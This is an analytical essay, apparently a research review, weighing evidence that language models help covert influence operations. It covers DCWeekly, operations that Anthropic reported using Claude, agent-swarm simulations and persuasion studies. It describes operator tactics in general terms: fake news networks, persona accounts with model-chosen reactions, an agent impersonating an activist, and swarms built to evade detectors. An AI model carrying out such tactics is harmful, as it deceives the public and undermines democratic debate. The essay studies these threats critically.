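The best evidence of what happens when a working operation adopts a model comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and invented its journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. The operators planted entirely false stories, such as one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, among routine news that made the site look genuine. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, using a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure.

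They dated the adoption of AI to 20 September. Before then, they could trace every article to one of a few other websites, mainly RT and the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the source's name with their own. From 20 September the wording was new, and searches for snippets found no match, though many articles still shared their facts, quotations and images with a story that another outlet had published the same day. One article from 20 September included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

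Wack and colleagues found that the site produced 2.4 times as much per day with AI as before. Because output had slowed in the two months before the switch, they used the busier months before the slowdown as their main baseline. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the date of the switch.

Copying an article takes less work than rewriting it, so a likely explanation for this result is that the operators had been short of suitable articles to copy. They could copy only articles that were already in English and had the right slant. Once a model could translate and rewrite articles, they could also use Fox News and Russian state media. Notes that the model left in some articles show that the operators told it to be cynical about NATO and to favour Republicans. Other notes contain scores for the importance of source articles, which suggests that the operators also used the model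 to choose stories.

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a program that groups words into topics, 28 in the main analysis, and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and one divided equally between two topics scores about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. It also rose after the switch for every other number of topics tested.

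This shows that the typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. A site with half its articles purely about football and half purely about Ukraine would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. A second program scored how clearly each article fitted a subject, from 0 to 1. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

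They also tested whether the additional articles were less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, each of whom saw work from only one period. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site about equally credible in both periods and were no less willing to share articles from after the switch.

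The survey suggests that the model let the operators publish more without losing persuasiveness, but provides no evidence that it made the text more persuasive. The comparison was demanding because the operators had taken the older articles from other outlets, whose writers had produced them. With ten articles from each period, all on one subject, the survey could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

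DCWeekly is only one site, and its operators chose when to switch to a language model. They may have hired staff, raised their budget or automated their publishing at the same time, and the slowdown before the switch could mean they were preparing a relaunch. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes. They also don't know what the articles cost, so the study supports the claim about output better than the claim about cost. The gain might have been larger or smaller for an operation that had been writing its own articles or copying from a larger supply.

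Broader comparisons provide even weaker evidence. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared data on operations from 2016 and 2024 and found a shift from indiscriminate repetition to more targeted and varied wording. This shift would be expected if operators had adopted language models, but the paper explicitly does not attribute it to AI. Changes to platforms, politics and detection over those eight years could also have contributed.

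### Three operations from 2026

The operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026 have no equivalent baseline, but they show what operators chose to use a model for. In each case, one can ask what the operators would have done without the model.

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for audiences on six continents. The company used Claude to write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalism, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The network seems to have supported whichever side paid. Anthropic found 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favourable to its government, but could not confirm who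 commissioned them.

The total averages only about 127 articles a site. DCWeekly published more than twice as many in eight months on a single site, and for most of that time its operators were copying. Language models are therefore more likely to have helped the French agency widen its range of languages and slants than publish more articles. A small agency could not easily have hired writers in 20 languages, although it could have used ordinary machine translation and accepted clumsier prose.

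One person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, produced invented news in Bengali that supported the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. The operator's program requested material from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images for another model to draw. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. Other software turned the material into audio and video and scheduled it for YouTube. The operator wanted the material to be simple enough for people in villages, many of whom could not read well, and boasted that nobody knew it was fake.

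Inventing and writing the stories at an hour each would take 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. One determined person could have done that without a model, but would have struggled to illustrate, voice and publish everything as well. The main gain was therefore probably that one person could run the whole process with little supervision. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for the work.

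Language models helped the Malaysian platform in a different way, because much of the work was programming. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the platform, sold it as a system for political operations. Its staff used Claude to build software that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. They also built control panels for about a thousand fake accounts and a system that rewrote real journalism for an invented news site called Malaysia Pulse.

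One of the control panels let a user set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. A count of the platform's articles would miss these views, which contain no text. A technology company could presumably have hired programmers to build the same system, so the language model's contribution was the time and wages it saved. The platform's figures for likes and views run into the millions, but Anthropic could not verify them, and a company selling influence has a reason to make its product look successful.

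### Software and paperwork

Anthropic found this shift from writing content to building an organisation in several of its other cases. A Russian-speaking operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to write news scripts, as well as employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote job descriptions and a procedure for dismissing staff after three warnings. The operator then scored employees' articles and asked the model whom to keep. In Iran, people working for state propaganda institutions used Claude to produce campaign plans, doctrine manuals and databases of people to target. They used it to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, as DiResta also notes.

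Musser's model leaves such work out. It assumes an existing propaganda outlet that has already paid for its staff and infrastructure, so it covers only the cost of each additional post. A new operation also has to pay for software, planning and management before it publishes anything. Musser notes that these fixed costs may be far larger than the cost of the content.

In an invented example, an operation spends $100,000 on setup and then publishes 50,000 posts at 44 cents each, for a total of $122,000. If a model cuts the cost of the posts by 70%, the operation saves $15,400, or about 13% of the total. If a model instead halves the setup cost, the operation saves $50,000, or about 41%. In a case like this, help with software could matter more than help with writing, especially to newcomers. An established agency that has already built its systems would gain less.

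The value of the paperwork is harder to assess. Anthropic believes the Iranian documents would have required a fully staffed programme office without a model, but it is not clear that the operations needed all of them, and a longer manual does not help a campaign reach more people. Models also make it easy to write impressive plans, so officials who judge an operation by its documents may fund work that achieves nothing. The loyalty contracts and staff scores are more clearly useful, because they helped one foreigner control what a local newsroom broadcast.

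Operators kept their doctrine and lists of approved sources in files that Claude reused over hundreds of sessions, so people could produce consistent propaganda without knowing one another. This is an early form of coordination, although people still directed the work.

### Whether text was scarce

The main sceptical reply to premise 1 is that models do write cheaply, but operations were never short of text. If writing is a fifth of an operation's costs, making it free saves only 20%. An operation that already has more posts than it can get anyone to read may gain nothing by writing more.

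The Internet Research Agency's record gives this some support. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Russian effort's team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, or two to three per person. If only the eighty or so employees who worked on the United States produced them, each averaged about 12 a week. Writing 12 posts takes less than two and a half hours at five an hour, the slowest speed in Musser's table. Blogs and memes take longer than tweets, and the count may omit many comments, but writing does not seem to have filled most employees' week.

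Recorded Future (2024) linked DCWeekly's successor network, which it calls CopyCop, to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who reportedly owned DCWeekly. Dougan denied that his sites belonged to a Russian operation. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (Recorded Future, 2024) reports that the network's new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media, while people had probably written the stories aimed at particular targets.

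The pattern continued as the network added more than 300 sites in 2025. Recorded Future examined 35 sites aimed at Americans and found that only six had carried the network's own planted stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Recorded Future also judged that a rival Russian network, Portal Kombat, was probably producing more material, but that CopyCop's stories regularly spread further. A shortage of good false stories and of influencers willing to promote them seems to have limited the network's reach.

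The rewritten news may still have been useful as background. It gave each site a history and a range of ordinary coverage, so that planted stories did not appear alone. An operation needs enough of these articles to make its sites look convincing, but publishing more beyond that point adds little.

Interviews with people who make or combat political content suggest that some kinds of text were still scarce. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and journalists in both countries and political consultants and influencers in India. AI helped most with working in more languages and formats, and with varying messages so that neither people nor software would notice the repetition. Daepp and colleagues also concluded that social context is a key bottleneck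 on whether content resonates or reaches people, which is close to the sceptics' view. But they did not interview foreign governments' covert operators, and the interviews took place before agents became capable.

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) also distinguishes new abilities from faster work, and concludes that AI very likely accelerated Iran's existing abilities "rather than creating new ones". The clearest benefits to Iran's propaganda were speed, visual and audio polish, and cultural reach. One group whose customers include the Iranian government said it could make a two-minute animated video in about 24 hours. Animation was probably a scarcer skill for that group than writing.

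The sceptical reply is therefore most convincing for large operations that already had staff, or could copy what they needed in a language they knew. It is less convincing for an advertising agency that wants to start publishing in 20 languages, or a Russian network starting a site in Swahili. It is least convincing for someone like the operator in Gaibandha, who had no staff to replace. If such a person would have run a much smaller operation or none without a model, nearly everything they publish counts as uplift in output, even if hardly anyone watches it.

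## Coordination among language-model agents

Premise 2 holds that language models can run many accounts in coordination. People use "coordination" to mean bulk writing, which does not by itself make accounts act together, but also scheduling and agents that adjust to one another. The evidence for each is very different.

### What counts as coordination

In bulk writing, one person asks a model for many posts and divides them among accounts. The Kenyan user who requested tweets in batches of fifty worked this way and did not need to tell the model which accounts would post them.

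Scheduling software makes accounts act at set times or under fixed rules. The operator in Gaibandha had a script that queued YouTube videos a month ahead. According to Anthropic, LKM Company's fake news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Scheduling doesn't require a language model, and networks of automated accounts used it long before ChatGPT.

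In mutual adjustment, agents change their behaviour in response to what other agents in the operation have done, without being told how to respond. For example, if a platform suspends the account that posted an operation's cartoons, another agent might detect the gap and start posting cartoons without an instruction or rule requiring it.

Similar behaviour is poor evidence that agents are adjusting to each other. Two agents with the same model and instructions will often act alike even if neither can see the other, so researchers cannot use the overlap scores that identify coordinated accounts to distinguish mutual adjustment from scheduling. A better test is to interfere with one agent and watch the rest. Suppose agent B shares a certain kind of post 30% of the time when agent A has just shared it, but 10% of the time when researchers have randomly blocked A from sharing it. The gap of 20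 percentage points shows that B responds to A. Without the random blocking, both might be reacting to the same news. Researchers would also have to read B's instructions to check whether it was told to copy A.

Outsiders can run a rough version of this test when a platform removes part of a network, by watching how the remaining accounts respond. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about risks in Africa, suggest looking for accounts that divide tasks between them, change their framing together, or redistribute work after a removal. But a human manager could have ordered any of this behaviour, and usually only the operator or the developer hosting the model can read the instructions.

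They also sort operations into four levels. At the first, people use models to write or translate. At the second, people still largely direct sets of synthetic personas. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents revise the campaign's intermediate objectives themselves. They call this last level speculative, and they warn against confusing coordination with autonomy. One program could adapt a thousand accounts to their audience's reactions without any account responding to another, and agents could respond to one another while a person approved every post.

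### The warning about swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned of operations that would combine coordination with autonomy. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to people and platforms. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

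The article lists five advances that matter for influence operations. One adversary could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node. Agents could map social networks and approach vulnerable communities with tailored appeals. They could imitate people well enough to evade detectors designed to find copied text. They could test millions of small variations and spread the successful ones. They could also stay active around the clock for long enough to shift a community's norms and even its language.

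Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors did not build or observe a swarm that did all this, but some of the research they cite supports parts of their account. For example, they cite the study of DCWeekly for the claim that AI can expand propaganda output without a loss of credibility, and other work in which models shifted firmly held beliefs in the laboratory. Their claims about whole swarms mostly describe what agents "could" or "may" do, and they call the routes from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims". They say that AI-supported election interference is no longer hypothetical, but their examples are deepfakes and fabricated news outlets, which people can make and publish without coordinating agents.

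Their main worry is synthetic consensus, in which many apparently independent voices make a view look widely held. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and reasonably treats each independent witness as doubling the odds. Five witnesses raise the odds from 1:1 to 32:1, or a probability of about 97%. If one operator controls all five, they should count as one witness at most, so the odds should be no higher than 2:1, or about 67%, and the reader's only mistake is believing the witnesses were independent.

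Five scripted accounts could mislead a reader just as well as five agents that adjust to one another. Schroeder and colleagues call only one danger "not theoretical", which is flooding the web with text so that future models will train on it. This doesn't require agents to respond to one another either. Their example, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, which requires only copying and scheduling.

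The argument that language-model agents pose a new kind of threat depends on what they gain by adjusting to one another. This could save labour, since nobody would have to write a rule for every situation, and could let an operation respond to events while its operator is away. It might also make the accounts harder to spot, because they would no longer share a rigid timetable. Simulations offer some evidence on whether agents adjust to one another, and a little on whether doing so makes them harder to spot.

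### Ten agents promoting a hashtag

Orlando and colleagues built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Each agent had a personality and a memory of its past interactions. In each round, its feed showed up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts chosen at random.

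The experiment varied what the operators knew about one another across three conditions, each with three runs of 50 rounds. In the first, the operators had a common goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the second, their instructions named the teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, in which each operator made three recommendations and a separate agent combined these into a ranked list of five strategies.

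The table gives average results. Density is the share of possible links between operators, through comments or re-shares, that formed. Higher values on the two similarity measures mean closer resemblance. The last column gives the figure for simulated ordinary users where the study reports one.

| Measure | Common goal only | Teammates named | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
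| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | n/a |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | n/a |
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | n/a |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | n/a |

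Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates were increased coordination almost as much as letting them deliberate. Consistent with this, one agent explained that it wanted to re-share a post because the post supported a teammate's message. When the agents discussed strategy, they arrived at familiar tactics, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and agreeing on shared phrases.

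In the first column, where no operator knew who its teammates were, 82% of operators' re-shares went to the other nine operators. That share would have been about 18% if they had chosen among the other 49 accounts at random and every account had posted equally often. Naming the teammates added 14 percentage points. The operators were all promoting the same candidate, so the posts most worth sharing were usually one another's. Most of the apparent teamwork therefore seems to come from a shared goal, as it would among genuine supporters.

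It is also doubtful whether the extra coordination arose without instruction. According to the main text, no condition gave agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but an appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the increase from 82% to 96% partly reflects agents following instructions. The appendix also states that a random draw determined which actions the agents took, while the model supplied the content. In the main text, agents choose their own actions. It is unclear how these accounts fit together, although chance alone would not explain why operators picked one another so often.

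The simulation was also small. A density of 0.89 means that about 80 of the 90 possible one-way links among the ten operators existed, so joint strategy had little room to improve on named teammates. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test the network measures for significance because each condition had only three runs. They do report significant differences in similarity and overlap, but they compared many pairs of posts or agents within the same few runs. These pairs are not independent, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

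The study also gives some reason to doubt that self-organising agents would be harder to spot. The operators' posts resembled one another far more than ordinary users' posts did, and their re-shares overlapped two to three times as much. Both kinds of similarity increased as the agents learned more about their team. But nobody had asked the agents to be inconspicuous, and all of them ran on one model, so a more careful operation might get a different result.

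### What a simulated audience can show

In this simulation, a language model played both the operators and the audience. This matters much more for claims about influence than for claims about coordination. The forty Llama agents in the audience had borrowed profiles and were not a sample of voters, but the ten Llama operators are a small, direct sample of a real swarm, which would also consist of language models.

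More than 80% of the sympathetic ordinary users had adopted the hashtag after exposure to ten of the operators' posts. Llama played these users, so the figure measures how readily it repeats a hashtag when playing a supporter. Real supporters might scroll past the posts, be busy, or find them repetitive. The operation also controlled one in five accounts, a share no operation could expect on a large platform.

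In the simulation, ordinary users re-shared the operators' posts more often when the operators knew who their teammates were. They did not comment more often, leaving about one comment for every three posts in all conditions, and the range of users who engaged with the operators did not widen.

### A thousand operators and a manager

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated operations on a much larger scale in *IO Factory*. Three of them had also co-written the *Science* article about swarms. Their main runs had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, all using Google's Gemma 4 31B. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the system could work at that size.

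A manager agent, which never posted, directed the operators. It received summaries of the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance. Each operator then acted on that guidance, its persona and what it could see on the platform. The campaign moved through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating results, and the software limited what agents could do in each. Central direction by a model involves more coordination than a fixed timetable, but less than operators adjusting to one another.

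Olejnik and colleagues report a "coordinated posting score" of 1.000 in every run with operators, but they do not define it. Because the score is the same in all these runs, it cannot show whether the agents coordinated better in some than in others. The results on the civilians' opinions, which the simulation stored as numbers from 0 to 10, are more informative.

The team ran each simulation 13 times with the operators and manager, and 13 times without them but with the same civilians and rules. They then calculated what they call directional lift:

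lift = (change with operators) − (change without operators)

Lift is the change in average opinion with operators minus the change without them, with the sign reversed for a campaign meant to lower opinion. It was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for support for eating insects, and 0.336 for a campaign to lower trust in public institutions. All three were statistically significant, though the largest was only about 3% of the scale.

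These changes depend on a rule that the researchers chose. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, a language model judges it, and the software changes the civilian's opinion by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is a weight for that civilian. The value of r falls as the civilian sees the same post again, λ is the update rate for that opinion, d is the direction in which the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence. If p is 0.5, τ is 0.4, γ is 0.8, λ is 0.1, and the other terms are 1, the opinion moves by 0.016. If the researchers had set λ at 0.2, the same posts would have moved it by 0.032, and the campaign would have looked roughly twice as effective.

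The software is programmed so that exposure to persuasive posts changes minds, and it calculates only how much exposure occurs, so the simulated audience is a bigger obstacle here than in the smaller study. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The comparison without operators is still useful because it removes any drift in opinion that the simulated civilians would have produced by themselves.

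The lift measures the effect of adding a managed campaign under the chosen rule, not the effect of coordination alone, because the runs without operators lacked both the thousand accounts and the manager. Isolating coordination would require a third set of runs with a thousand operators and no manager. Orlando and colleagues included operators in every run, so they can show what knowledge of teammates added but not what the operation as a whole achieved.

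The larger simulation supports a modest version of premise 2. One system can give a thousand agents different personas, pass them guidance and keep them working on one campaign. But these agents worked on a platform built for the simulation, and Olejnik and colleagues leave platform moderation to future work. A real operator also has to keep its accounts from being removed.

### A model that decided when accounts should react

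Recorded operations took place on real platforms among real people, but outsiders cannot rerun events with the model removed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial network of more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, whose operator sold political influence to clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political alignment. The operator used Claude to write responses in the appropriate languages, to write prompts for image generators, and to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, based on its persona and the client's aims.

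Anthropic considered those decisions the most novel part of the case. They go beyond writing in bulk and posting on a fixed schedule. Automating them could save a lot of labour. If each of 100 accounts considers 50 posts a day, a person taking ten seconds per decision would need almost 14 hours to make all 5,000, before writing any comments. A model can make them while the operator does something else, and can keep a socialist persona from accidentally endorsing a conservative post.

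It is less clear that the accounts coordinated with one another, because Anthropic does not report that any persona changed its behaviour in response to another. Claude reacted to other people's posts on behalf of many personas. The operation engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, though none of its content went viral. Anthropic thinks it was pursuing sustained engagement with moderate political views.

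People still decided whose interests the network would serve. The clients wanted particular narratives promoted, and the operator kept a separate portfolio of narratives for each client. The model chose the individual reactions, so Anthropic's word for this kind of use, "semi-autonomously", seems accurate.

### A shared agent with a lasting memory

In 2026, Anthropic linked a network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The network used a model to coordinate people. At least four of those involved worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. Anthropic saw no shared account infrastructure or signs of coordination between them, but they all used the same agent platform, which they called Viktor.

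Each workspace on the platform kept long-term memory files, which users gradually filled with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine into the memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. An automated system also ran groups of Instagram accounts, coordinated their posting schedules and adapted the content to different audiences. Early posts avoided naming the group, so they looked like neutral news.

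The agent did some work that a schedule could not do. The users had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, in which it had to respond to whatever they wrote. The contacts apparently did not know that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network also scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, and analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build files on dozens of them.

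The workspaces produced consistent material because they contained the same doctrine and playbook, not because the agents adjusted to one another. If one user changed the list of banned words and others reused the new list, the output of several workspaces would change together because of an instruction a person had written, though an outsider might take this for spontaneous coordination.

People also controlled more of this operation than its technology suggests. Correctors passed content to managers for review, and a committee approved material. The users referred to their contracts and to the group's leadership. Anthropic thinks the work was probably assigned centrally but could not verify how much control the centre had. A disciplined political organisation might keep its committee even if the agents could work without one, because a post that departs from its doctrine could embarrass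 it.

### Whether a fully autonomous operation exists

The crude Iranian and Chinese campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported are the best candidates for a fully autonomous operation on real platforms. US officials say agents handled every stage. But agents can open accounts and fill them with posts without responding to one another.

No swarm of the kind described in the *Science* article has been documented. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and described such swarms as mainly experimental. This is compatible with what the US officials said, since a campaign can be autonomous without its agents being adaptive or well coordinated.

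Developers' tests suggest that models still struggle to do every stage of a campaign well. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Opus 5 it had not trained to refuse harmful requests remained "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of another model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. Each test scenario had 70 success criteria, so a model could attempt the whole campaign and still fail by this standard. The reported campaigns in Iran and China may have failed in this way.

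The lack of a documented swarm is only moderate evidence that none exists. Much of the public detail comes from companies that can read users' requests to their models. An operator who wanted to run hundreds of agents unsupervised would have good reason to choose an open-weight model, as the operators in Iran and China did, because its developer could not see the requests. Operations with committees and human editors may therefore be overrepresented in the public record. However, a swarm that reached many people would leave accounts and posts on platforms, which others could examine.

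Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations of people and agents to come before fully autonomous ones. Models perform unevenly in African languages, and grammatical text can still lack the political and historical references that make a speaker sound local. People can supply established accounts and reputations, which agents would have to build from scratch. In Ethiopia, the government already organises what researchers call a "media army", along with paid activists and supporters abroad. These people divide tasks, aim messages at different audiences and respond to events. Agents could take over some of this work without having to coordinate by themselves.

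## How persuasive generated propaganda is

An influence operation changes few minds if people find its posts unconvincing, however well its accounts work together. Premise 3 is that generated text persuades people at least as well as human propaganda does. Researchers have tested whether readers can tell generated text from human text, whether they agree with it after reading it, and whether any change in their views lasts and affects what they do. Readers may mistake a generated post for human writing and still find it unconvincing, or accept an argument they know a machine wrote.

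### Telling generated text from human text

Most readers do little better than guess when they try to identify AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to identify AI-generated self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who write with language models every day do much better and can point to specific clues.

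Short posts give readers less to judge by. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from real users' tweets. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.92 for tweets written by people.

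In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 43% of the AI-altered posts and wrongly attributed about 22% of the human-written posts to AI, so their judgements were better than random but not reliable. At these rates, if readers saw 1,000 posts, 100 of them altered by AI, they would correctly suspect 43 and wrongly suspect about 200. Most of the posts they suspected would therefore be human-written.

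Fake accounts can also talk to one another, so readers may have to judge a whole discussion. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a real Reddit thread beside a generated one. Participants picked the human thread 61% of the time overall, but only 56% when the other came from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. Ordinary readers have a harder task because nobody tells them that one thread is fake or gives them a real one for comparison.

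Knowing that an AI wrote a message may not make people much less likely to be persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which researchers told some readers that an AI had written a political message and others that a human had. Almost all believed the label, but the AI label reduced the message's effect by only about one point on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The labels did not reveal a hidden sponsor, however, and a reader might accept an AI's argument for a tax cut but reject it on learning that a foreign government had ordered it.

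### Real propaganda against GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on agreement with generated propaganda, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each article's topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the article stating its main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics to show the style and structure. GPT-3 wrote three versions per topic, and the team discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long.

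In a December 2021 survey, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of six topics and rated their agreement with a one-sentence summary of each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. They also rated the claims for the other four topics without reading about them, which provided the control figure.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim | Effect in percentage points |
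|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | n/a |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, with a better-written prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| GPT-3, with a better-written prompt and the best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 |

With no human selection, GPT-3's articles had 83% of the effect of the originals (19.1/23.0). After a person removed the two of its 18 articles that never made the intended claim, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The comparison in the last row is biased in GPT-3's favour because the "best" articles were those that had produced the most agreement in the survey itself. An operator could not know beforehand which articles those were, and the originals were not selected this way.

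The size of both effects should be interpreted with caution. Many participants had probably never heard these claims, so their answers immediately after reading may partly reflect understanding of the article rather than persuasion. The originals were also a weak comparison, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. GPT-3's prompt included the sentences on which the survey questions were based, which may have given its articles an advantage on those questions. But readers also rated its articles at least as highly as the originals for credibility and style, where the prompt gave no similar advantage.

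Other studies have also found little difference in persuasiveness between human and generated text. Wack and colleagues' survey of DCWeekly articles found no significant loss of persuasiveness after the site adopted AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments, with almost 54,000 participants, in which AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

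### Conversations with newer models

Newer models can also respond to a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model prompted to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. The study estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 if they had initially disagreed.

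Training for persuasion made a large difference to small models. Researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of an open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters from about six points to nine, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. However, training the second model took 56,283 conversations with recorded changes of opinion, and few operators have such data.

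Telling a model to use facts and evidence also raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which is evidence against the common fear that personalised messages will be much more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points.

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but their claims also became less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because an instruction to invent information made one model less accurate but no more persuasive. However, an operation that uses disposable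 fake accounts has little reason to care about accuracy if errors have no consequences for it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers, by 5.9. The models normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to about 50 words and made them wait as long as a debater would, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The models' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which is difficult to do in a short reply on social media.

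### Single messages and short posts

A generated message can persuade without a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, some participants only read a 200-word message. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than its message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports experiments by other researchers in which neither conversations nor heavily customised messages seemed to work better than one basic argument.

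Experiments with posts also favour the models. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants read six posts apparently from charities and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Generated appeals outperformed human ones, with or without personalisation. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared generated arguments with human comments that had changed someone's mind online. They thought the generated argument more likely to succeed in 83% of cases, though this measures bystanders' predictions rather than actual persuasion.

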